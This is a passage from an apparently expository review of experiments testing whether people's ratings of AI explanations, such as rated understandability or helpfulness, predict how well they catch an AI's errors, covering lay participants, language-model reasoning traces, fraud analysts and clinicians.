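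Only two test questions covered error detection, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from explanations. In the main task, though, explanations also did not raise accuracy beyond what people achieved with the model's confidence alone. People in the explanation group had to pass a short quiz on reading the charts before taking part. This screening may have exaggerated their advantage in knowledge of the model, and it makes their lack of an advantage in finding errors slightly stronger evidence against a benefit.

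After each case, participants rated how well they understood the model's decision-making. The explanation group gave higher ratings than the two groups that saw confidence or reliability figures without explanations. Its ratings were not significantly higher than those of the group that saw only predictions, even though the test showed that this group knew far less about the model. Papantonis and Belle suggest that people who see only predictions assume the model reasons as they do, while people who also see figures about its uncertainty are more modest. The rating was therefore a poor measure of how well people knew the model, and knowing the model was not enough to find errors.

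The same experiment is evidence against using a feeling of understanding to decide which cases to check. People felt they understood the model best when both they and the model were confident, with ratings about 5% to 8% higher than in other cases. In the explanation group, seeing the model's help in those cases made answers slightly but significantly less accurate. People may still have answered more of those cases correctly than the harder ones, so the ratings could have been a fair guide to which cases were easy but not to which advice was bad.

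Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a sharper conflict in the property-price experiments mentioned earlier. Seeing how a simple model worked helped people predict its estimates but made them less able to notice and correct its large mistakes. They suspected that the extra information overloaded people. Someone looking at a list of weights may pay less attention to the unusual feature of a flat that makes the estimate absurd. Participants also said they were more confident in one model than in another, but Buçinca and colleagues note that this difference did not show up in their decisions.

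### Who follows the advice

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, before and after seeing an AI's answer. The AI was right on six of the cars, and about half of the participants also saw feature attributions. Participants then rated the AI's transparency on four statements, including "I could understand why and how this AI makes the recommendations", so the score is close to rated understandability.

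The researchers counted helpful switches, from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and harmful switches, from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. People who rated transparency higher made more of both, with almost identical standardised effects (0.174 for helpful switches and 0.173 for harmful ones). Higher ratings therefore predicted more switching to the AI's answer, but not better judgment about when to switch.

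Matschak and colleagues also split the link with harmful switches into three parts:

total = direct link + link through trust + link through responsibility

0.173 = −0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217.

The negative number means that, among people who trusted the AI's competence equally and held it equally responsible for the outcome, those who felt they understood it better made fewer harmful switches. The positive numbers mean that people who felt they understood the AI better also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and that both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches.

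If the split is right, feeling that one understands an AI is useful in itself, but the deference that usually comes with it cancels the benefit. The split is uncertain because ratings of transparency and trust correlated at 0.77, so few people scored high on one and low on the other, and the model had little data for separating their effects. The researchers also did not assign levels of trust at random. The equal totals are a firmer result because they do not depend on the split.

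This matches the result for the trust-related rating in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, where people who gave higher ratings were more accurate but also overrelied more on the AI. People who felt more autonomous were less accurate and overrelied less (both correlations were −0.15). Both ratings seem to reflect how much people followed the AI. No rating was positively correlated with learning about the task, and people who enjoyed the task more had learned very slightly less.

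Even people's reports of their own reliance can be hard to interpret. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI agreed with it more often overall, with a correlation of 0.425. But the reported correlations within the three display groups were all negative, between −0.17 and −0.35. As in the invented example of fluent and terse designs, the positive overall correlation must come from differences between the groups, so it can't be used to identify which individuals depend too much on the AI.

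### The cost of checking

Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) ran one of the best-known tests of whether explanations help people and AI together outperform either alone. According to Papantonis and Belle, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence outperformed both the AI and people working alone when people and the AI were about equally accurate, but adding explanations did not improve results further. Lai and colleagues cite the study among those in which explanations made people more likely to follow wrong advice.

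*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that such results depend on how much effort it takes people to check. Bansal's participants judged the sentiment of reviews, which may have been so easy that they had little need for explanations, and answered LSAT questions, where the explanations may have been too hard to follow. In the paper's own experiments, people tried to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation was easy to check.

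A simple inequality captures the idea. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability *q*, reading the explanation reveals an error with probability *d*, and accepting an error costs the person *L*. Reading the explanation in order to check the answer is worth an effort of *c* only if

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, reading catches half of its errors and each error costs $10, reading is worth up to 50 cents of effort. A rating of how easy an explanation is to follow mainly reflects *c* and may not reflect *d* at all. If a highlighted word could support either answer, for example, *d* is zero and even the clearest explanation is useless for checking. In the used-car experiment, people who held the AI responsible made more harmful switches, possibly because *L* felt smaller to them.

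In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld make the importance of *d* explicit by arguing that explanations help people outperform the AI only if the explanations let them verify its answer. A route drawn through a maze lets people do this, because anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. A list of the features that mattered most to a prediction usually doesn't let people verify the prediction, because a model can weigh sensible features and still be wrong. Their argument implies that rated understandability should be most useful where readers can check each step against something they can see or already know.

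The LSAT results from Cohen and colleagues fit this quite well. Readers can check a verbal argument against the question. Participants rated the new language-model explanations clearer than the expert explanations taken from Bansal's study (4.40 against 3.70), and they corrected more of the AI's errors when they read the language-model explanations. On the visual puzzles, readers had to match a prose description to shapes in a grid, which is probably harder to check, and a high rating of understanding went with few corrections. This comparison is only suggestive, because each display had 20 participants and the two tasks used different models.

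Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an answer, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) found that interfaces that did this reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, but people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the interfaces work by making the task harder, which would also explain why people disliked them. A developer who kept the best-liked interface would have lost much of the protection against wrong advice. But the ratings were of the experience of using the interface, and an explanation may be just as easy to understand when people have to answer first.

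## Experiments with language-model explanations and reasoning traces

Most of the explanations described so far were highlights, charts or rules that researchers added to a model's output. A chatbot usually explains its answer unprompted, in prose that can be just as fluent when the answer is wrong. People often ask chatbots questions they could not answer themselves, so the explanation may be the only basis they have for deciding whether to believe the answer.

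### Hard exam questions

Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates online and gave them maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They wanted participants who knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve most of the problems. Each person judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes long reasoning traces, were correct. Four of the answers were right, and each correct judgement earned 25 cents.

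About 25 people saw each of these five displays:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, similar to what commercial chatbots show
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, which a different model wrote after being told to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which that other model gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

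In one problem, for example, R1 correctly evaluated an integral. The favourable half of the two-sided explanation went through the calculation. The critical half listed possible slips, such as a wrong sign or a missing factor of one half, without showing that R1 had made any of them.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
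| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their figures for traces don't support that conclusion. People who saw traces accepted about 15 points more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and no more of the wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw two-sided explanations did. People with two-sided explanations accepted about seven points less of both right and wrong answers than people with traces, which is an advantage if accepting an error does serious harm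 and a disadvantage if the AI is usually right.

These differences are all uncertain because each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements. The gap in discrimination between the trace and the answer alone is about 15 points, with a margin of error of about 19 points even if all judgements are treated as independent.

The benefit of the explanations also seems to have depended on what participants already knew. When participants said they could not solve a problem, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly with the answer alone and 58.9% with a trace. When they said they knew the solution immediately, they judged 80.0% correctly with the answer alone and 63.6% with a trace. This second comparison is based on few judgements, but someone who can already check the answer has little to gain from reading a trace.

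### What it meant when people said an explanation helped

After each verdict, everyone who had seen an explanation answered yes or no to the question "Did the AI reasoning help you understand how the model reached its answer?" Palod and colleagues treat this as a rating of helpfulness, but the wording makes it close to rated understandability.

People said that 83.0% of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how R1 reached its answer, compared with 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. But the model that wrote the one-sided explanations was given only the problem and R1's answer, so it had no information about R1's reasoning. A developer who chose a display by this rating would have picked the one-sided explanations, even though people accepted the most errors with them.

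The same data can also show whether people judged better when they found an explanation helpful. The published percentages do not separate right answers from wrong ones, but the counts can be worked out from them. For reasoning traces that people called helpful, the steps are:

1. People made 200 judgements with traces and said yes after 56.5% of them, which is 113.
2. They accepted 86.7% of those 113 answers, which is 98.
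3. Of the accepted answers, 43.9% were wrong. That makes 43 wrong answers and 55 right ones.
4. Their verdicts were correct in 55.8% of the 113 cases, which is 63. Since 55 of these were right answers that they accepted, the other eight were wrong answers that they rejected.
5. So 51 of the 113 answers were wrong (43 + 8) and 62 were right. People accepted 55 of the 62 right answers and 43 of the 51 wrong ones.

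The same steps give the counts for the other displays:

| Display and reply | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, helped | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) | 4 points |
| Trace, did not help | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) | 30 points |
| Summary, helped | 55 of 66 (83%) | 44 of 62 (71%) | 12 points |
| Summary, did not help | 11 of 34 (32%) | 7 of 38 (18%) | 14 points |
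| One-sided, helped | 66 of 84 (79%) | 49 of 82 (60%) | 19 points |
| One-sided, did not help | 8 of 16 (50%) | 9 of 18 (50%) | 0 points |
| Two-sided, helped | 53 of 73 (73%) | 30 of 66 (45%) | 27 points |
| Two-sided, did not help | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 2 points |

The counts add up to the overall rates in the earlier table. With traces, for example, people accepted 43 + 11 = 54 of the 100 wrong answers. (The two-sided counts add up to 192 judgements, which fits 24 people instead of 25.)

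When people said a reasoning trace had helped them, they accepted nearly every answer and could barely tell right ones from wrong ones. When they said it had not helped, they rejected most of the wrong answers. The pattern was reversed for two-sided and one-sided explanations, where people told right answers from wrong ones well only when they said the explanation had helped. For summaries, whether people said they had been helped made almost no difference. A developer who had learned what the rating meant for one kind of explanation therefore could not assume that it meant the same for another.

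It is unclear why traces differed from one-sided explanations, since both led to the answer without arguing against it. One reason may be that raw traces include the model's expressions of doubt. In the integral problem, R1 rechecked several times whether a rule it had used was valid. Someone who saw a trace keep returning to the same doubt might reject the answer and also say that the trace had not helped, whereas a one-sided explanation would have left the doubt out.

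The difference between the displays may also be partly chance, and Palod and colleagues report no significance test for it. When people said yes, discrimination was 26 points worse with traces, with a margin of error of about 23 points, and 25 points better with two-sided explanations, give or take 31. The two displays differ by 51 points, give or take 39. These margins treat all judgements as independent, although each person made eight of them and four of the problems were the same for everyone. If the true margin for the difference were about 30% wider, the interval would include zero.

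Another problem is that people gave their verdict before their rating, so someone who had just accepted an answer may have rated its explanation understandable partly to be consistent. The rating would then be a result of the decision, so an overseer could not use it as a warning. An experimenter could test this by asking half the participants for the rating first.

The ratings may still have contained a little information about whether the answer was right. Answers were right 55% of the time when people said the trace had helped and 44% when they said it had not. The difference went in the same direction with every display, and across all four combined it was 52% against 45%, which is just small enough to be due to chance. But people acted as if the ratings were much more informative, accepting 87% of the answers whose traces they called helpful.

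### Six ways to lay out the reasoning

Developers can also change how a model presents its reasoning, for example by asking it to plan first. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats, using reasoning written by GPT-5. The simplest gave a direct answer, and another solved the problem step by step. A majority-vote format showed one of five attempts and how many of the five agreed. The other three made a plan and carried it out, split the problem into smaller questions, or filled in a general template for that type of problem.

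The problems involved school arithmetic, logic puzzles, and questions that required combining facts from several passages. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats. They planted a single error in some of the explanations. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, looked for errors on one problem and rated the formats on another. At the end, they said which format they preferred overall.

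| Format | Preferred overall | Ease of understanding, out of 5 | Located the planted error | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then solve | 26% | 3.62 | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 4.12 | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Smaller questions | 22% | 3.28 | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Template | 14% | 3.08 | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 3.66 | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Majority vote | 0% | 3.61 | 73.2% | 12.5% |

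People located little more than half of the errors in the most popular format, planning and then solving, and it had the second-highest rate of false alarms (errors reported in correct explanations). Lim and colleagues emphasise this mismatch between preference and performance. However, the format rated easiest to understand, plain steps, also had the lowest rate of false alarms and the highest share of errors located.

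Ranking all six formats gives a similar result. Rated ease of understanding has a rank correlation of about 0.5 with locating errors and about 0.7 with having few false alarms. For preference, the correlations are about 0.1 and −0.4. Someone choosing a format from ratings alone would therefore have done better to use ease of understanding than preference.

This advantage depends heavily on one format, plain steps. Without it, the correlation between ease and locating errors falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the correlation between ease and false alarms falls from 0.7 to 0.4. With only six formats, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The performance figures are also rough, because at most 50 people checked each format for errors, and they were split between a correct version and a faulty one. A false-alarm rate of 7.7% could mean two mistakes in 26 explanations,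 and 20.8% could mean five in 24.

The error test also differed between formats. For questions that combined facts from several passages, the researchers planted errors in only two formats, the smaller questions and the template, so some of the differences in locating errors may reflect the problems rather than the layout. Participants rated ease on a different problem from the one they had checked for errors. This is useful because they couldn't base the rating on how the error search had gone, but it might weaken any real relationship between rated ease and success at locating errors.

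Participants gave better answers to more specific questions at the end of the study than to the general one about preference. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made it easiest to follow the steps, 21 of the 50 people chose plain steps and 11 chose the plan. When asked which made errors easiest to locate, 13 chose smaller questions and ten chose plain steps, and people did locate the most errors in those two formats. Participants had less insight into false alarms, because the smaller questions they favoured for finding errors also led them to report the most errors that weren't there.

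Plain steps and reasoning traces look alike, but good ratings went with good performance in Lim and colleagues' study and with poor discrimination in the exam study. This may be because Lim and colleagues compared the average results of six designs, while the split by helpfulness in the exam study compares judgements within a design. The tasks also differed. GPT-5's explanations averaged fewer than four steps, on problems where a reader could redo the arithmetic or look back at the text. R1's traces were much longer, and most readers couldn't solve the problems. If Fok and Weld are right that explanations help when people can use them to verify the answer, ease of understanding should predict performance better on the first kind of task.

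### When ratings rise for good and bad reasons

Kim and colleagues found that explanations and links to sources could both raise people's ratings of a chatbot's answers while having opposite effects on how many errors people accepted. In their main experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with help from a fictional assistant. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Each participant saw eight responses, half of them wrong. Each response came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer and whether it contained information that helped them decide.

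Explanations and sources each raised both of these ratings. They also made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Both led people to accept more of the right answers, but explanations also led them to accept more of the wrong ones, while sources led them to accept fewer. A developer who saw only the ratings would not have known that explanations increased overreliance.

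Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people accepted those answers less often than wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. This suggests that readers do react to the content of an explanation when it contains a visible flaw. The evidence is weaker than for the other effects because the contradictions occurred naturally in three of 12 explanations, and those three may have differed from the rest in other ways.

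An earlier, smaller study by Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, had similar results. Participants, 16 in each condition, checked facts with a language model's help. As Kim and colleagues summarise it, explanations made people rely on the model more, including when it was wrong, and inconsistencies in the explanations could reduce this overreliance. The study also tested explanations that argued for and against a claim, much like the two-sided ones in the exam study.

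Confidence was no better a guide in the interviews that Kim and colleagues held before their main experiment. Sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants accepted it in nine. Their confidence in those nine answers averaged 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 for the right answers they accepted. They then retried the questions with extra prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation. Confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases and fell in eight, but only three answers changed.

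One of the participants who did change their mind had accepted ChatGPT's answer to the rice puzzle until they checked the sources. ChatGPT had assumed the wrong size for a Go board.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. According to Palod and colleagues, people in this study were also too confident, overestimating the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations.

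Law, Li and colleagues (2026) asked more directly about understanding in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. Participants with jobs related to data analysis read ten chatbot statements about visits to an online shop. One group saw only the statements, another also saw the computer code behind them, and a third saw the statements with citations that opened a panel listing the analysis steps and their results. In the second of two experiments, which had 90 participants, four of the ten statements were false, and the citation group's panel marked the errors in red. All participants rated how accurate each statement seemed and, at the end, how well they understood the steps the AI had taken, both on scales from −3 to +3.

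| Display | Rated understanding | Rated accuracy of true statements | Rated accuracy of false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements alone | 0.97 | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code | 1.90 | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Citations | 1.77 | 2.79 | −2.17 |

People rated their understanding higher with either kind of explanation than with none, and both kinds did help. But rated understanding was nearly the same for code and citations, while the ratings of false statements differed by more than two points. On average, people who saw code were undecided about false statements, while people who saw citations firmly rejected them. The red marks probably account for much of this difference, because people only had to believe them. The experiment is therefore a better test of what ratings of understanding fail to measure than of how well people can find errors from a list of steps.

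In the first experiment, where every statement was true, people reported understanding the AI better with citations (2.40) than with code (1.47). Citations no longer rated higher in the experiment with errors. One participant found the steps perfectly clear, and so couldn't see how the AI had made such serious mistakes. The two experiments had different participants, so the comparison is loose, but a display that exposes a system's errors may get a lower score for understanding because it shows people something that makes no sense.

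Tools for checking reasoning traces can also get good ratings that are hard to interpret. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a long trace into steps, flags the ones that seem wrong and shows which later steps depend on them. Sixteen people tried it and gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. In a separate technical test on 13 traces, the system caught about 80% of the faulty steps, but only about 31% of the steps it flagged were actually faulty. The designers had accepted false alarms in order to miss fewer errors, and expected users to check each flag. The 6.25 rating does not measure how well users can tell the true flags from the false ones.

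### Impressions of what a system can do

An overseer also has to know a system's weaknesses to anticipate certain kinds of errors. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations reveal an obvious weakness. They used models that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers, and removed the colour from some of the pictures before giving them to the models. The 160 participants always saw the pictures in colour and did not know about the change. Half saw only the models' answers, and the other half also saw the explanations.

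One question was whether a picture contained more large yellow shiny objects than metal things. A model given the picture in greyscale wrongly answered yes, with the explanation that there was a large yellow shiny cylinder. The model had no colour information, so it had presumably taken "yellow" from the question. A participant reading this explanation would have had reason to think that the model could recognise colours, even if it had got the answer wrong.

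The researchers used only grey pictures that had led the models to a wrong answer. For these, participants rated the models' ability to recognise colours at about 1.7 out of 5 without explanations and 2.2 with them, averaged over the models and sets of pictures. Ratings of overall competence rose from about 1.7 to 2.0, and ratings of the ability to recognise shapes and materials also rose.

The higher ratings for shapes and materials could be accurate, since removing the colour from a picture leaves the shapes visible. The higher rating for colour clearly went in the wrong direction, because the models lacked that ability and the explanations made people somewhat less suspicious of it. People were not completely misled, though. They had already inferred from wrong answers alone that something was amiss, and they still gave colour a low score of 2.2 and rated it below shape.

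The number of explanations people see at once can also matter. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Manasi Sharma and colleagues in which people trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones when they saw each response on its own. Someone who uses a chatbot at work normally sees one explanation at a time, so that setup is closer to their situation than a side-by-side test.

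### Studies that leave out the human decision

Two papers whose titles suggest they directly test whether ratings reflect usefulness did not measure people's decisions. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirenius and colleagues (2022) compared explanations from language models that only wrote explanations with those from models that produced an answer and an explanation together. Explanations from the first kind scored higher for validity and factual correctness and were closer to explanations written by people. They were no more useful for "downstream classification", in which another model chooses an answer with the explanation as input.

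That result is weak evidence about human overseers, because a model and a person can use the same text differently. Kunz and colleagues observed that the second kind of model often made things up, which lowered its scores, but that the inventions may have given the classifier useful context. A person who noticed an invented fact would be more likely to distrust the whole explanation.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, covered more of the tasks that matter for oversight. They had language models write prose explanations of the feature attributions from a model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. In an earlier study, explanations produced by the same process had scored between 4 and 5 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and comprehensibility. The researchers then tested whether the explanations helped with five tasks, including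 judging how far off a forecast was and predicting how it would respond to a changed input. But the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 stood in for human readers in all five tasks.

The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. In one test, the judges estimated the size of the forecast's error with no explanation, the real explanation, or an explanation of a different week's forecast. They were right 45.0%, 47.9% and 45.8% of the time, respectively, and their average confidence was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 out of 5. Most of the small rise in confidence therefore also occurred with the explanation for the wrong week.

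The most worrying result came from forecasts based on corrupted data, such as implausibly low electricity use in winter. The judges had to say whether each forecast was reliable. Without an explanation, they accepted 95.0% of the normal forecasts and 70.0% of the corrupted ones. With an explanation, they accepted 98.3% and 85.0%. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well the judges told the forecasts apart, fell from 25 points to 13. The explanations described the corrupted inputs as if they were normal, which may have reassured the judges.

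If human overseers behaved the same way, a text that scored well for comprehensibility would make them worse at noticing when a system had received bad data. Lukassen and colleagues think the gap between a text's quality and its usefulness could be even larger for people, since fluent writing tends to sway them, but they say this needs testing. They note evidence that language models agree with human raters on broad qualities of a text but are less reliable at checking numbers. Most of the study's tasks depended on numbers.

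## Studies of experts and of professional tasks

Most participants in the experiments so far were crowd workers or students doing unfamiliar tasks. Overseers in hospitals and banks usually know their field, and an expert may notice a flaw that a lay reader would miss. In Weisberg's experiments, irrelevant remarks about the brain made bad explanations more satisfying to lay people but not to neuroscientists. If the same holds for explanations of AI, a high rating from an expert should be more informative than one from a layperson.

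### Three kinds of expertise

"Expert" can mean someone who knows the task, machine learning, or the explanation method. Suppose a heatmap over a chest X-ray highlights a corner. A radiologist knows that no sign of disease would appear there. A machine learning engineer knows that image classifiers sometimes rely on labels printed on the images, which vary by hospital, and may suspect that there is one in the corner. Someone who knows the explanation method understands that the heatmap shows which area affected the model's output, but not what in that area mattered.

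Knowledge of the task helps people catch wrong outputs, knowledge of machine learning helps them foresee where a system will fail, and knowledge of the explanation method stops them from reading too much into a display. Few people have all three, and studies of "experts" mostly recruit people who know the task.

### Fraud analysts at work

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts. The analysts accepted or declined real payments to an online shop that were hard for the shop's fraud model to classify. They first saw only the payment details, then also the model's risk score, and finally also an explanation listing the six factors that had most raised or lowered the score. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP (which uses Shapley values) or TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees). Half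 of the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy.

| Display | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 59.5 seconds |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 seconds |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 seconds |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 seconds |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 seconds |

The analysts rated each explanation for completeness, usefulness and whether it had helped them decide faster. TreeInterpreter got the most positive ratings, but analysts were least accurate with it. Accuracy differed by at most about three points across the three methods, with a margin of error of about eight, so this mismatch means little. The ratings did reflect speed, which people can notice without knowing whether their decision was right. Analysts gave LIME the lowest ratings for helping them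 decide faster, and they were slowest with it.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. About 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work, and analysts could escalate a doubtful payment to a senior colleague. The researchers measured the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would cost the shop. A missed fraud counted as a loss of three times the payment's value, and a wrongly blocked sale as 0.8 times its value. The analysts reviewed 500 payments with each display and, after each one, rated their confidence and the quality of the information.

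| Display | Rated the information 4 or 5 out of 5 | Sure of the decision | Revenue lost | Fraud caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 43% | 12% | 9.5% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 54% | 24% | 8.9% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 64% | 27% | 9.7% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 60% | 33% | 10.0% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Details, score and LIME | 68% | 36% | 11.6% | 38.7% | 2.6% |

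LIME had the highest ratings on both questions and the largest loss of revenue, but no explanation produced a statistically significant difference in revenue from the score alone. The differences in fraud caught are also uncertain, because each display covered only about 75 frauds. Explanations did slow the analysts down, from 51 seconds per payment with the score alone to 58–67 seconds.

Escalation is a useful check on the confidence ratings, because analysts who are surer of their decisions should hand fewer payments to someone else. When analysts saw the score, their confidence rose and escalations fell by more than half. With explanations, the confidence they reported in the questionnaire rose again, but escalations did not fall further.

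Practice could account for some of the rise in ratings, since the explanations always came after the other displays. But it cannot explain the low ratings when analysts saw two sets of fake explanations at the end of the experiment. One set listed factors at random, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. The analysts rated the information much lower than when they had only the payment details, even though those details and the score were still on the screen.

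So these experts did recognise bad explanations, and far more clearly than the crowd workers who saw random heatmaps in Chu and colleagues' experiment. Yet the shop lost no more with the fake explanations (9.0%) than with the real ones (9.7%). The ratings correctly distinguished good explanations from bad ones but did not predict better decisions, because even the good explanations did not help and no display changed decisions much.

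Interviews with the three analysts suggest why bad explanations did no harm. One stopped using explanations that did not make sense, and found that this made the work faster. Another considered them carefully only if they consistently fitted what the analyst already knew, and the third double-checked them. At least one analyst, then, responded to a poor explanation by ignoring it rather than by doubting the model's score or escalating the payment.

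### Ratings and diagnoses

Medicine has many more studies of this kind. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments and improved diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. The counts do not show whether trust rose in the same studies where diagnosis improved, or whether larger gains in one came with larger gains in the other, so the similar proportions do not establish that the two rise together.

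*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest example of ratings and decisions improving together. The 222 physicians in the study included radiologists as well as internal and emergency medicine doctors, who have less training in reading X-rays. They all diagnosed chest X-rays using written advice, with or without a mark on the image showing where the problem was.

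| Effect of marking the image | Accuracy | Rated quality of the advice, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal and emergency medicine | +5.7 points | +0.24 |
| Radiologists | +3.4 points | +0.11 |

Only the gains for the non-radiologists were statistically significant, but the group that benefited more also raised its ratings more. However, all of the advice was correct, so a display that only made doctors more willing to follow it would have produced the same results. Radiologists' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. When the researchers labelled the same advice as coming from an AI instead of a human, confidence rose by a highly significant 0.32 points, while accuracy rose by a non-significant three points.

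In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians judged whether pictures of skin lesions showed melanoma or a harmless mole. They worked first without help, then with the diagnosis of an AI that made mistakes, and finally with both its diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named features that dermatologists look for, such as grey patterns, and outlined them on the picture.

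Seeing the AI's diagnosis raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding an explanation raised it by only another 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. With the explanation, clinicians also agreed with 67.9% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, up from 63.0% without it, though this difference was not significant either. The explanation raised their confidence by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%, so a hospital that relied on these ratings would have expected a much larger improvement in diagnosis than it got.

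A follow-up with a similar system did find a benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists were right 79.9% of the time with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% of the time when they also saw an explanation. The new system showed only the explanation that the AI was most confident about, while the old one had shown them all, and the new study had no questions about trust and confidence. The researchers suggest that both changes may help explain the better result. Without those questions, the study cannot show whether ratings would have risen with accuracy. The dermatologists had already seen the same pictures without explanations, so a second look may also account for some of the gain.

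Doctors may not notice how an explanation affects them. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) tested two types of explanation on 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, who read chest X-rays with advice from an AI. Local explanations pointed to an area of the image, while global ones gave more general reasons and showed similar images from earlier patients. When the AI was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the AI was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones.

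Local explanations were therefore better overall, unless the AI was wrong on more than three quarters of cases. But Paul Yi, a senior author of the study, says in Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* that they also led physicians to trust the AI more quickly, whether or not it was right. Prinster and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation affected performance and trust even when physicians were unaware of the effect. People can't report an effect in a questionnaire if they haven't noticed it.

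Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians spot a biased AI model. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. Some of the models assisting the clinicians were biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without help. A biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and 9.1 points with heatmaps as explanations, and the difference was not significant. The main results concern decisions rather than ratings, but they show that expertise and an explanation together may not be enough to catch an error.

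*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) is the study closest to the subject of rated understandability. In it, 33 physicians and medical students rated eight kinds of explanation, and no explanation, on scales from 1 to 5. For each kind, each participant also made diagnoses using one right and one wrong AI diagnosis. Participants rated a written report with a box drawn around the problem easiest to understand, at 4.18, and heatmaps hardest, at 2.73. Heatmaps also led to the most false diagnoses.

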